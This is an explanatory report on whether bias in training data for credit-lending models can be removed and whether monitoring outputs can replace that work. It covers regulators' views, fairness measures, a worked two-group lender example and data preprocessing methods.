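# Dataset bias in AI: whether it can be removed, and whether assessing outputs can take the place of removing it

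## The dispute, and how a lending model works

Lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Many of these models are now built with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns that went with repayment or default in old loan files, called training data, and applies them to new applicants. Dataset bias is a flaw in the training data that can lead a model to treat some group of people worse without good reason. For example, the group may hardly appear in the files, or earlier discrimination may have shaped the results in them. Some people in finance hold that a firm must remove this bias from its data before it uses a model. Others think the bias can never be fully removed, and that a firm should instead test and monitor what the model does.

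Jem Davis, chief compliance officer at the Bank of England, argued for monitoring at a London summit on 16 March 2026. Asked how banks could prepare their data for AI without carrying over old prejudices, she said that "you're probably not going to be able to eliminate bias completely", but that it was "something you can actively manage", according to City AM's *Bank of England*, a news report of the session. She said the aim was to be "bias aware", and that a bank with good governance would test its models on diverse data sets and monitor outcomes. She offered this as her own view, so it should not be taken as Bank policy.

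Firms had told UK regulators something different. In *FS2/23* (2023), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers, summarised 54 responses to a discussion paper on AI. Most respondents thought that AI's harms to consumers come mainly from the data. Most also agreed that the data behind an AI system should be "representative, diverse, and free from bias", and most wanted firms to concentrate on mitigating data bias. Only some suggested that firms monitor outcomes for their customers.

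The responses were more mixed than that suggests. One proposed remedy was to document biases in data, which a firm would do if it expected them to remain. Elsewhere, respondents urged regulators to focus on outcomes for consumers and markets, and about half of those who discussed metrics ranked consumer outcomes as the most important. The summary is anonymous and mostly uses "most" and "some" instead of counts, so an outsider can't tell how many firms wanted both data that is "free from bias" and supervision based on outcomes. These views don't contradict each other, but meeting the first requirement would involve quite different work for a bank than meeting the second.

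Two credit-risk specialists discussed the same question in a webinar that the trade body UK Finance wrote up in March 2024. Joe Breeden said that data reflect the world, and "I don't know any societies on Earth that don't have bias". Steve Finlay wanted lenders to examine their data before building a model, whereas they had usually assessed the model afterwards. He argued that machine learning lets lenders use data sources they would rarely have used with older regression methods, so people blame the algorithm when the cause is "actually the new data". He also said that the industry had long treated bias in regression-based scoring as almost unimportant, but that people now expect near perfection, much as they do of self-driving cars. The dispute is therefore partly about the standard of comparison, since a new model can be less biased than the scorecard it replaces and still be far from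 unbiased.

The argument extends beyond Britain. In November 2026 the chairman of the State Bank of India, C. S. Setty, warned that biased AI could shut out rural, small and first-time borrowers. He wanted inclusion to be a core principle in the design and deployment of these systems, according to Rediff's *SBI Chairman Urges Financial Inclusion In AI Lending Systems* (2026). The same month an American campaign group, Better Markets, complained that new guidance from the federal supervisor of national banks left each bank to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group wants an explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports.

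### Three questions and three positions

The dispute involves three questions. The first is whether a dataset can be free of bias. The second is whether it must be free of bias before anyone uses a model built on it. The third is whether output assessment can do the job that cleaning the data was supposed to do. Output assessment means measuring a model's decisions and their results for each group, before release and then repeatedly during use.

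An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2024) call a model without any kind of bias "generally impossible" in *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, a research note by FCA staff that does not set FCA policy. If they are right, and bias in the data is part of the reason, then complete bias removal (requiring that training data contain no bias of any relevant kind before a firm builds on them) would rule out every existing lending model, including old regression scorecards. Few of the respondents who wrote "free from bias" can have wanted that. They probably meant free from the bias that a firm can find and remove with reasonable effort.

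But the impossibility of fully removing bias doesn't show that output assessment works either. A lender that can't remove all the bias from its records may also be unable to detect the remaining bias in its decisions. Concluding that we can manage bias we can't eliminate requires evidence about how well the methods for managing it work.

People also mean different things by "bias". Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues restrict the word to unjustified differences between groups, and they accept that some differences are justified, such as differences in income when deciding whether someone can afford a loan. A lender wants its model to discriminate between good and bad risks. So before anyone can ask whether a dataset is free of bias, someone has to decide which differences count as bias, and that can't be determined from the data.

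Three positions have grown up around these questions.

The case for cleaning the data first is that a model reproduces the patterns in its training data, so a fault there reaches every later decision. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) say in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* that fairness secured before training will carry through the later steps of development. That looks too strong, because the later steps can add bias of their own. The summary page for the FCA's staff *Research Note* names data problems as the main potential source of bias but also lists modelling choices, such as which variables to include. There is also a practical reason to look early. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is pressing lenders to test their credit models for bias now, because retraining takes months and the EU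 will class credit scoring as high-risk from December 2027.

The manage-and-monitor position focuses on lending decisions because they are what harm applicants. A flaw in the data that never changes a decision harms no applicant, and a model built on good data can still go wrong later as the applicants or the economy change. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, took this position at the Singapore FinTech Festival in 2025. According to The Asian Banker, she stressed testing outcomes as models go into production and continuously monitoring for drift and bias.

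Others would do both, in proportion to the risk. The fullest statement of this view is in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022), which gives the views of 21 experts from industry and academia, not those of the Bank. They wanted more checks where the stakes are higher, so more for consumer credit than for a chatbot. They also thought it "not realistic" to list features that every dataset must leave out, since a permitted feature can stand in for a forbidden one. Some of the 2023 respondents also asked for proportionate guidance. This approach would reduce the work for a chatbot, but a consumer lending model would still need both done properly, and the principle leaves open how much data work is enough before monitoring takes over.

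The extent of the harm is uncertain. Research for the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), a UK body that represents consumers, found it likely that algorithms bring bias into decisions. It gave two reasons: the algorithms run on historic data, and postcode, credit history and low income often go together with protected characteristics (traits, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts different treatment). The research found strong anecdotal evidence, but not categorical proof that the algorithms were the cause.

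### From old loan files to a new decision

Where one can step in depends on how a credit model works, and the mechanics are simpler than the vocabulary suggests.

A lender begins with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, written together as $X$, such as income, years in the current job, missed payments and perhaps a postcode. It also contains a label, $Y$, which is 1 if the loan was repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. Someone has to choose what counts as default. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. Under a twelve-month label, a borrower who stops paying in month thirteen is still recorded as $Y=1$.

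Lenders often rely on leaving protected characteristics out of the records, which does little to prevent bias. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it because a model can predict the missing characteristic from other features. A permitted feature that helps predict it is called a proxy.

Next comes training. In logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scorecards, the model gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted total into a score between 0 and 1:

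$$s(X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k)}}$$

The training program then looks for the weights that make the following sum, taken over all past loans, as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\ln s(X_i)+(1-y_i)\ln(1-s(X_i))\,\big]$$

The sum is the total of the penalties for being wrong. A borrower with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to it if they repaid and about 2.3 if they defaulted. Every loan adds one term and no term refers to groups, so a group with few loans has little effect on the weights unless someone changes the sum.

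The gap in approval rates between groups depends on the type of model as well as the data. Alcarva trained several kinds of model on the same lender's applications, with the sensitive attributes left out. The logistic regression approved people from a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup at 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group. A neural network, which can pick up much more complex patterns, was better at telling repayers from defaulters. It ranked a random repayer above a random defaulter 79% of the time, against 73% for the regression, but it approved the disadvantaged subgroup at only 0.58 times the comparison group's rate. Both models used the same data, so the extra gap came from what the more flexible model could extract from it. Nobody had yet cleaned the data, so the result doesn't refute the people who would clean it first, but it does mean that assessing a dataset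 isn't enough to assess a model trained on it.

For a new applicant, the trained model produces a score $s(X)$, its estimate of the probability that this person will repay. The lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold $t$, which it chooses on business grounds. If a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £900, lending breaks even at a score of 0.9. A lender that accepts more risk or charges a different price would choose a different threshold, and it can change the threshold quickly without retraining the model. In some firms the score only guides a loan officer, who may overrule it, and these decisions can also lead to different outcomes for different groups.

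Months later, the borrower repays or defaults, and the lender records the outcome as a label for the next model. A refused applicant has no outcome to record, so the current threshold determines whose outcomes can appear in future training data.

A lender can intervene at several points along this line:

- before training, by changing the records, the labels or the weight that each loan carries;
- during training, by adding a fairness condition to the sum that the program minimises;
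- after training, by output correction, which means changing a finished model's decisions, for instance by moving thresholds, while the training data stay as they were;
- in use, by output assessment.

Kozodoi and colleagues describe drawbacks of the first three approaches. Changing the data is not always possible or practical. Intervening in training requires full access to the model and its data, and because credit is heavily regulated, a lender may need approval for a changed risk model. Correcting decisions afterwards works on any set of scores, whoever built the model, but it is often less effective and can greatly reduce accuracy.

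Output assessment is different because measuring outputs does not change them. A bank that monitors its approval rates and finds a gap still has to make a change at one of the other points. "Managing" bias, in Davis's sense, therefore has to include correction as well as measurement.

The foreword to the 2022 forum report notes that AI can also be used earlier, in marketing a loan before anyone applies. Approval rates count only applicants, so they leave out people who never saw the offer.

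### A lender with two groups

The rest of this report uses a made-up lender as its example. The lender has records of 10,000 past loans and receives 10,000 new applications in one month. Its customers fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past loans in the training data | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Repaid | 7,200 (90%) | 1,600 (80%) |
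| Defaulted | 800 | 400 |
| New applications in the month | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 4,800 (60%) | 900 (45%) |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. For repayment, the base rates in the training data are 90% and 80%. Group B accounts for a fifth of the loans and a third of the defaults. The table doesn't show why B's default rate is higher. Members of B may have had lower incomes, the lender may have charged them more, which made default more likely, or its staff may have chosen B's borrowers less carefully. The two percentages also describe only people who got loans, and the month's applicants may be rather different.

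Four measures recur in arguments about lenders like this one. In the formulas, $D=1$ means the lender approves the application, and $G$ is the applicant's group.

The approval ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most approved group:

$$\frac{P(D=1\mid G=B)}{P(D=1\mid G=A)}=\frac{0.45}{0.60}=0.75$$

Hardt and colleagues describe a formal version of the American "80% rule", under which a ratio of 0.8 or less signals disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others. The example lender's ratio is below 0.8, because it approved 900 people from B and would have needed to approve 960 to reach that figure. The ratio of 0.67 that Alcarva measured would correspond to about 800 approvals.

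The ratio is easy to compute, but a lender can game it. Our lender could raise it to 1 by approving another 300 members of B at random. Hardt and colleagues make this objection to any measure based only on approval rates, since a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Their own two measures also take into account whether the loan is repaid.

Equal opportunity requires a lender to approve people who would repay at the same rate in every group:

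$$P(D=1\mid Y=1,\,G=A)=P(D=1\mid Y=1,\,G=B)$$

Alcarva reports a shortfall here too. Among people who repaid, the logistic regression approved the disadvantaged subgroup at a rate 16.5 percentage points lower.

Equalised odds requires the same of people who would repay and, separately, of people who would default:

$$P(D=1\mid Y=y,\,G=A)=P(D=1\mid Y=y,\,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

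Equal treatment matters even for future defaulters. Kozodoi and colleagues, who call this measure "separation", explain that a loan someone can't repay leaves them in debt and makes credit harder to get later, so a group that gets too many such loans is harmed.

Predictive parity, which they call "sufficiency", turns the condition round and requires approved people to repay at the same rate in every group:

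$$P(Y=1\mid D=1,\,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid D=1,\,G=B)$$

The measures differ in what a lender must know to use them. A lender can calculate the approval ratio on the day it makes its decisions. It can check predictive parity only after the loans have run long enough to show who repaid. Waiting is not enough for equal opportunity and equalised odds, because they also depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

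Everyone in the example's 10,000 training files received a loan, so the repayment rates of 90% and 80% are the two sides of the predictive parity formula, and the lender's past decisions missed parity by ten percentage points. The files contain nobody the lender turned down, so they cannot show whether those decisions also failed equal opportunity.

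## Kinds of dataset bias, and whether each can be removed

The example lender's 10,000 files could be biased in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. More data or a careful check removes some faults, but removing others would require information that nobody has, or a decision about what counts as fair.

### Who is in the files

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates bias, which distorts a result systematically, from random error, which balances out on average. Group B repaid 80% of its 2,000 loans. Chance alone could easily put that figure 1.8 percentage points too high or too low, compared with 0.7 points for group A's 8,000 loans. Four times as many loans would halve this random error. But if the lender's staff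 chose B's borrowers carelessly, another million loans from the same staff would make the figure more precise without correcting the bias.

Unequal representation is a mismatch between a group's share of the training data and its share of the people the model will score. In the example, B makes up a fifth of both, so B is small but not under-represented. If B made up half of the applicants, the lender could restore the balance by counting each loan to B four times. But it would still have only 2,000 of B's borrowers to learn from, and reweighting adds no information about kinds of applicant who aren't among them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied US credit records, drawing on a panel of 50 million consumers, and found that credit scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Neither reweighting the groups nor training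 a separate model for each did much to close the gap.

Selection bias arises because the files include only people the lender approved. The direct way to remove it is to approve some applicants at random, because their results represent those of all applicants. This is expensive. If the example lender made 500 loans to people it would normally refuse and 70% repaid, it would earn £35,000 and lose £135,000, at £100 earned per repaid loan and £900 lost per default.

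*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested nine ways of correcting the training data without random approvals. It checked them against a rare sample of randomly approved loans from Monedo, a lender that normally accepted 20–40% of applicants. Only four methods did better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. The best one guesses whether some refused applicants would have repaid and adds them to the training data. It raised the chance that the model would rank a random repayer above a random defaulter from 79.8% to 81.7%. Labelling every refused applicant a defaulter cut that chance to 66.8%. In a simulation, where the researchers knew everyone's true result, the best method recovered about a quarter of the loss that selection had caused.

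How far such a correction can go depends on why the lender refused people. Let $a=1$ mean that it approved an applicant. If it decided using only the features in the file, then

$$P(a=1\mid X,Y)=P(a=1\mid X)$$

If, among people with the same recorded features, approval had nothing to do with whether they would repay, the lender can reweight its borrowers to resemble its applicants, except for kinds of people it never approved. That condition fails if staff overruled the score because of something that isn't in the file, and reweighting by the recorded features then won't remove the bias. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse someone over a county court judgment that the scorecard leaves out. A lender usually can't tell which situation it is in, because the facts that would settle it are missing from its files. Not knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid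 also limits what monitoring can measure.

### What the files contain

Some records are wrong. For example, one person's default can end up in the file of another person with the same name. PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* reports that in 2025 companies gave administrative responses to about 540,800 complaints made to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, because fraud, scams or identity theft kept them from confirming that the person was their customer. A complaint doesn't prove an error, and many errors never lead to a complaint. A lender can correct the errors it finds by checking files against payment records, but the rest remain in the data.

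A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among people aged about 30, payments at least 90 days late were most often for phone, TV and energy bills, followed by medical bills. Credit cards, car loans, student loans and mortgages accounted for far fewer. A mortgage lender that used "any payment 90 days late" as its label would largely be predicting unpaid household bills.

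Default on other kinds of loan might still be a useful label for a mortgage lender, since Blattner and Nelson found that it correlated closely with mortgage default among approved borrowers. The lender could use mortgage default instead, but it would have fewer defaults to learn from and would have to wait longer for them. It can replace a bad label with a better one, but it still has to choose which label to use.

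Other files are correct but nearly empty. According to staff calculations in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025), 7 million US adults have no credit record and another 25 million have files too thin to score. Together they make up about an eighth of the adult population.

Sparse credit records can harm a group even if the errors they cause are random. For example, half of a group's applicants might have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half a 65% chance. A lender that approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 90% would approve the safer half if it had full records. With no records, it could only give everyone the group's average of 80%, so it would approve nobody.

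Blattner and Nelson estimate that the random error in credit scores, measured by its standard deviation, was 2.2 times as large for minority mortgage applicants as for others. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for both groups cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Equal precision requires new facts about people, such as whether they pay their rent on time, which a better algorithm can't supply. Even complete credit files would probably leave some of the gap in accuracy, because differences in what the files contained explained only about half of it. Blattner and Nelson attribute the rest to differences in how lenders report defaults and in how predictable repayment is in each group.

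Outdated data are a problem because conditions change. A lender might train its model on loans from years when interest rates were low. If group B has more variable-rate loans, a rise in rates will hit B harder, and the model will underestimate B's risk. Retraining on recent loans helps, but with a label that takes twelve months to observe, the newest loan the lender can use is already a year old.

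### Why deleting the protected characteristic fails

Suppose the example lender deletes the column that records each borrower's group but keeps one proxy for it, the postcode, which shows whether the borrower lives in the North or South district. The model uses only the postcode. Assume for simplicity that everyone in group A has a 90% chance of repaying and everyone in group B an 80% chance, wherever they live.

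| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans to group B | 400 | 1,600 |
| Repaid | 6,620 (89%) | 2,180 (84%) |

The model gives people in North a score of 0.89 and people in South a score of 0.84. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.87, and each group's new applicants are split between North and South in the same proportions as before, it approves 87.5% of A and 20% of B. The approval ratio is 0.23, although the model never used the group column. The lender also refuses the 1,000 members of A who live in South, although they are exactly as likely to repay as A's other members.

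Deleting the column narrowed the gap, since the lender would otherwise have approved all of A and none of B. To close the rest of the gap, the lender would also have to delete the postcode and everything else that differs between the groups. In real files, features such as income and missed payments also separate good borrowers from bad ones within each group. A lender that deleted every proxy would lose that information and couldn't identify the good borrowers in B.

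US credit scores can't use race, yet Bakker and colleagues found average scores of 719 for White people and 621 for Black people in 2020. Most of that gap comes from missed payments, so it doesn't prove that the scores rely on proxies for race. The risk of proxies is greater with newer kinds of data. Hiller and Jones, in *Who's Keeping Score?*, warn that social media activity, college grades and even the time of day when someone applies can be highly correlated with race and national origin. Lenders use such data partly to reach people with little credit history, so making up for that missing history can introduce more proxies.

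A lender can look for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) applies this idea to the amounts each feature adds to or subtracts from a person's score. If those amounts predict a person's group better than chance, the lending model treats the groups differently. This can happen even when approval rates are equal, because one feature may lower one group's scores while another raises them by as much.

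A proxy can bias a model even if it is too weak to reliably test the model for bias. The company behind VantageScore, a widely used credit score, reported in 2022 that its scores had no racial bias, based on a test that used ZIP codes to estimate race. Bakker and colleagues repeated the test with individual records of race and found that risk differed by race among people with the same score. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a payment within four years, compared with 47% of White people. They traced most of the difference between the two tests' results to the use of ZIP codes.

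### Accurate records of an unjust world

Even if the lender fixed every fault described so far, group B might still repay less often. Employers may pay its members less for the same work, or other lenders may charge them more. The files would then be an accurate record of people who had been treated unfairly.

Bakker and colleagues offer the best evidence on how such gaps arise. At age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years. Differences in income and wealth explained at most 10–35% of the gaps between groups. To measure the effect of where people grew up, the researchers compared children who moved at different ages. For each extra year a child spent in a place where 1 percentage point fewer people fell behind, the child's own chance of falling behind as an adult was 0.02 percentage points lower. On this estimate,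 childhood surroundings account for at least half of the difference between hometowns. The evidence that they also help to explain the racial gap is only suggestive. People can reasonably disagree about how much of this is injustice, but much of the difference a lender finds at 30 seems to date from before the person could borrow.

These records contain no errors for a lender to correct. The lender could alter true records, for example by relabelling some of B's defaults as repaid, and the model would then approve more people in B. But it would also predict less accurately, and some of the extra borrowers would take on debts they couldn't repay. The inequality would remain, and it can affect later credit files because, as Blattner and Nelson point out, people who can't get credit now will have less credit history later.

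### The assumptions that every learning method needs

Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" in a different sense. Inductive bias is an assumption that a method relies on to make predictions about cases its data don't cover. Suppose past borrowers on £20,000 a year repaid 80% of the time, those on £40,000 repaid 90% of the time, and the data include nobody on £30,000. If someone on £30,000 applies, the data alone give no reason to prefer an estimate of 85% to one of 5%, because any number of curves pass through the two known points. The method has to assume something, such as that repayment rises steadily with income.

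A lender can't remove inductive bias, the assumptions a method uses to learn from data, and shouldn't want to, because a method without them couldn't learn anything. The assumptions can be wrong, and one definition in *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) limits "bias" to systematic error from erroneous assumptions in the learning algorithm. The assumptions can also suit one group better than another, which is one reason to compare several models on the same data, as Alcarva did. But "bias" in the sense of assumptions is different from "bias" in the sense of unfairness, so the fact that every model needs assumptions doesn't show that every model treats some group unfairly.

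### NIST's three categories

Schwartz and colleagues sort bias in AI into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutional rules and practices that favour some groups over others, and can occur without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples, incorrect data, and models that are too simple or fit the data too closely. Human bias comes from systematic errors in people's thinking. NIST's announcement of the publication gives the example of using a person's neighbourhood to fill in missing information about them.

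Unrepresentative, wrong, thin and outdated files are all forms of statistical, or computational, bias. An accurate record of an unjust world reflects systemic bias. Human bias affects both which label a lender picks and what a loan officer does with a score, and even a perfect dataset wouldn't correct the loan officer's bias. Schwartz and colleagues complain that most remedies still address only computational bias. They add that making people aware of their biases doesn't bring those biases under control.

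The executive summary of the same document asserts, without a derivation, that it is "not possible to achieve zero risk of bias in an AI system". This statement is about whole systems, including the people who build and use them, so it could be true even if a particular dataset were free of a particular bias. People nevertheless often cite such statements as proof that data can't be cleaned.

### Classifiers that recognise datasets

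Researchers in image recognition have spent over a decade testing whether they can build an unbiased dataset. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve datasets and trained a classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier should do little better than chance, which was 8%. It was right 39% of the time. On close-up pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The differences between datasets also affected object recognition, as a program trained to recognise cars on one dataset did about half as well, on average, on the others.

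Khosla, Zhou and colleagues wrote in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012) that it was still unclear whether anyone could create an unbiased dataset with limited resources. They tried to work around the problem by training a model with one set of weights for what the datasets had in common and a separate set for each dataset's peculiarities.

Image datasets then grew much larger and more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with three of the largest. A neural network correctly identified which dataset an image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. As a check, they also split a single dataset at random into pretend datasets. With no general pattern to learn, the network could do the task only by memorising individual images.

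Later researchers disagree about what the network had picked up. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) still got 63.8% accuracy after replacing each picture with a one-sentence description, and 73.2% using only the outlines of objects. They concluded that the collections differ in content. For instance, one has more outdoor scenes with people, and another has more digital graphics.

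*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) attributes most of the accuracy to image size. Each collection has its own typical sizes, and shrinking the pictures to a standard format leaves traces of the original size. When the researchers gave the trained networks meaningless textures that were originally 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned 75–83% of them to the collection where that size is common. When a program grouped real pictures by content, without information about their sources, the groups matched the sources only 47% of the time.

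Both findings can be right. Written descriptions carry little trace of image size, so the collections' contents must differ to some extent. But collections can hold different proportions of the same subjects without forming separate groups. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the content features they had used for grouping, it reached 67%, though traces of image size may have helped it.

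The experiments show that large collections can keep recognisable characteristics even after years of effort to make them varied, but they are not direct evidence about social bias. Liu and He warn that they are studying how well a dataset covers the world, and note that a set of pictures of indoor furniture would be mostly free of social bias but would represent the world very badly. The experiments also suggest some caution about tests for proxies. A classifier might tell B's loan files from A's because a branch that mostly serves B writes dates in a different format. That difference harms nobody unless it affects the score, so Ferrara's test, which uses only each feature's effect on the score, is a better guide than a test on the raw files.

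### Is bias inevitable?

The general case that nobody can ever fully remove bias from data has four premises:

1. Every dataset includes some people and facts and leaves out others, and it measures what it includes imperfectly.
2. To remove bias, someone has to compare the data with a true standard.
3. For traits such as creditworthiness, nobody can observe that standard.
4. People disagree about which standard is the right one.

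Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, make the last two premises precise. They distinguish the "construct space", which holds the traits a decision should ideally be based on, from the "observed space", which holds the data. In their example, a college wants students with grit but has only questionnaire results. Similarly, a lender wants reliable borrowers but has only a list of missed payments. Decision-makers must therefore assume something about how the data relate to the trait, and the paper describes two such assumptions.

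The first is "what you see is what you get". It holds that people who differ by some amount in the trait differ by nearly the same amount in the data. If $d(p,q)$ is the true distance between two people, $g(p)$ and $g(q)$ are their records, and $\hat d$ is the distance between records, then for every pair

$$\left|\,d(p,q)-\hat d(g(p),g(q))\,\right|\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. The opposite assumption is "we're all equal": taken as a whole, the groups have the same trait, so any difference between them in the data comes from how the data arose. Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if it gives similar decisions to people who are truly similar. They show that one can guarantee this only under "what you see is what you get", and that once someone drops that assumption no procedure can guarantee it. "We're all equal" supports a different goal, which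 is to avoid discrimination between groups.

The repayment rates of groups A and B differ by ten percentage points. If the data describe the borrowers accurately, this difference is real and an unbiased dataset should keep it. If the groups are actually equal, the whole difference is bias. It could also be partly real and partly bias, and we can't tell from the 10,000 files how much of it is bias.

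This is a strong argument, but each premise is weaker than it looks.

Making any dataset involves selection and measurement, but that doesn't make every dataset biased for every purpose. A complete list of a bank's loans has no selection bias if the question is about those loans, and a random sample of applicants has only random error. Torralba and Efros remark that it makes little sense to speak of a bias-free picture of the world without naming an observer and a task. Once someone has named the task, it makes sense to ask whether the data have a particular bias, and sometimes one can check.

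In practice, measuring a dataset's bias requires only a better dataset to compare it with, and one may be available. This avoids the endless regress that seems to follow from Torralba and Efros's point that comparing a dataset with the real world would require the world itself to come as a dataset. In 2015, the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million US adults, or 11%, had had no credit record in December 2010. In 2025, it used a new source of data and a corrected method to lower that estimate to 13.5 million, or 5.8%, and its estimate of the number with records that could not produce a score rose by almost as much, according to Orrick's *CFPB issues correction of “credit invisibles” estimate* (2025). The new figure may be wrong too, but the bureau found and removed a large error without having a perfect count. Other errors can be repaired without any standard for comparison. For example, a lender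 that finds two people's debts in one file can separate them without knowing how creditworthy either person is.

Whether anyone can observe creditworthiness depends on its definition. If it means whether a person will repay a particular loan within twelve months, a lender can find out by approving applicants at random, as Monedo did. Blattner and Nelson approximated this more cheaply by tracking how rejected mortgage applicants did on other debts, such as car loans. But people who call loan data unjust are usually asking a broader question about how borrowers would repay if others had treated them fairly. A lender could answer part of that by varying its interest rates at random to see how many defaults its own rates cause, but it can't find out how its applicants would repay if they had grown up somewhere else.

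Disagreement about standards affects how bias is measured. A 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that tests based on different definitions of bias give opposite results. Among people with the same score, Black borrowers fell behind more often, so the scores seem too generous to them. Yet among people who go on to have the same repayment results, scores still differ between groups, which suggests that the scores are too harsh on the lower-scoring groups. This conflict between fairness measures is a problem of its own. But people do agree on some standards. Nobody wants another person's default in their file, and few would defend a model that uses ten-year-old data when newer data are available. A legislature or a bank's board can also adopt a standard for a given purpose, and a dataset can then be checked against it.

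The argument shows that complete bias removal is an unreasonable demand, because some kinds of bias have no observable or agreed standard. It doesn't show that a lender must accept any particular fault. A lender can measure wrong records, unequal representation and selection bias against a stated target and reduce them, sometimes to nearly nothing.

Bias is worth reducing even if some will always remain. Blattner and Nelson estimate that better information about minority applicants would remove about half of the gap in approvals, which would matter a great deal to the people affected. However, Kozodoi and colleagues found that while a small reduction in selection bias could make predictions considerably more accurate, correcting further made them worse, because the corrections introduce errors of their own. They were measuring accuracy, and a lender that also wanted to narrow the gap between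 groups might accept some loss of accuracy and correct further.

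## Changing the training data before use

A lender that wants less bias in its training data can add records or change the labels, the features, or how much each record counts. It then trains the model on the altered data in the usual way. Each method suits a particular kind of bias and assumes something about how that bias arose, and the lender usually can't confirm that assumption from the data alone.

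### Adding records

The most direct remedy for a group with few records is to collect more. To know group B's repayment rate as precisely as group A's, the example lender would need about 14,200 loans to B, more than it has for A, because a rate of 80% varies more from sample to sample than a rate of 90%. It has 2,000 and approves 900 a month, so it would need nearly fourteen more months of lending, then another twelve to see whether the last of those loans were repaid. Buying another lender's records would be quicker, but extra records help only if the people in them resemble the people the model will score, and the other lender's staff may have chosen B's borrowers differently.

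Synthetic records are a cheaper substitute for real ones. A common technique, SMOTE, takes a real record, finds a similar one with the same label, and invents a record between the two. It might use two members of B who earned £22,000 and £26,000 and both repaid to create a third who earned £24,000 and also repaid. This addresses the same shortage of records, but it assumes that people in between behave like their neighbours. It adds no new facts about B, and it can distort the scores. If the example lender invented records until all four combinations of group and result were as common as A's repaid loans, it would add 18,800 invented loans to its 10,000 real ones. Half the loans in each group would then be defaults, so a score of 0.9 would no longer mean a 90% chance of repayment.

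In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that invent whole records, using six types of model on ten prediction tasks from five datasets. When the methods treated bias in one characteristic, such as sex, they narrowed the equal opportunity gap for that characteristic by averages of 29% and 43%. But they roughly doubled the gap in approval rates for an untreated characteristic, such as race. The researchers, who were proposing a rival method, suggest this happens because inventing whole records changes the link between every feature and the label.

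### Changing the labels

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out several of the methods that people still use. They measure discrimination in a dataset as the difference between the groups' shares of good labels, which for the example lender is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Their method of relabelling, which they call "massaging", removes that difference in four steps:

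1. Train a preliminary model on the files and score every borrower.
2. List B's defaulters from the highest score down, and A's repayers from the lowest score up.
3. Reverse the labels of the first $M$ people on each list.
4. Train the final model on the altered files.

The number of labels to reverse on each list is the gap multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total:

$$M=\frac{0.10\times 2{,}000\times 8{,}000}{10{,}000}=160$$

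The 160 defaulters in B who looked most like repayers now count as having repaid, and the 160 repayers in A who looked most like defaulters now count as having defaulted. Both groups now have a recorded repayment rate of 88%. The method keeps the total number of good labels the same because Kamiran and Calders assume that whoever uses the model has a limited number of loans or places to give out.

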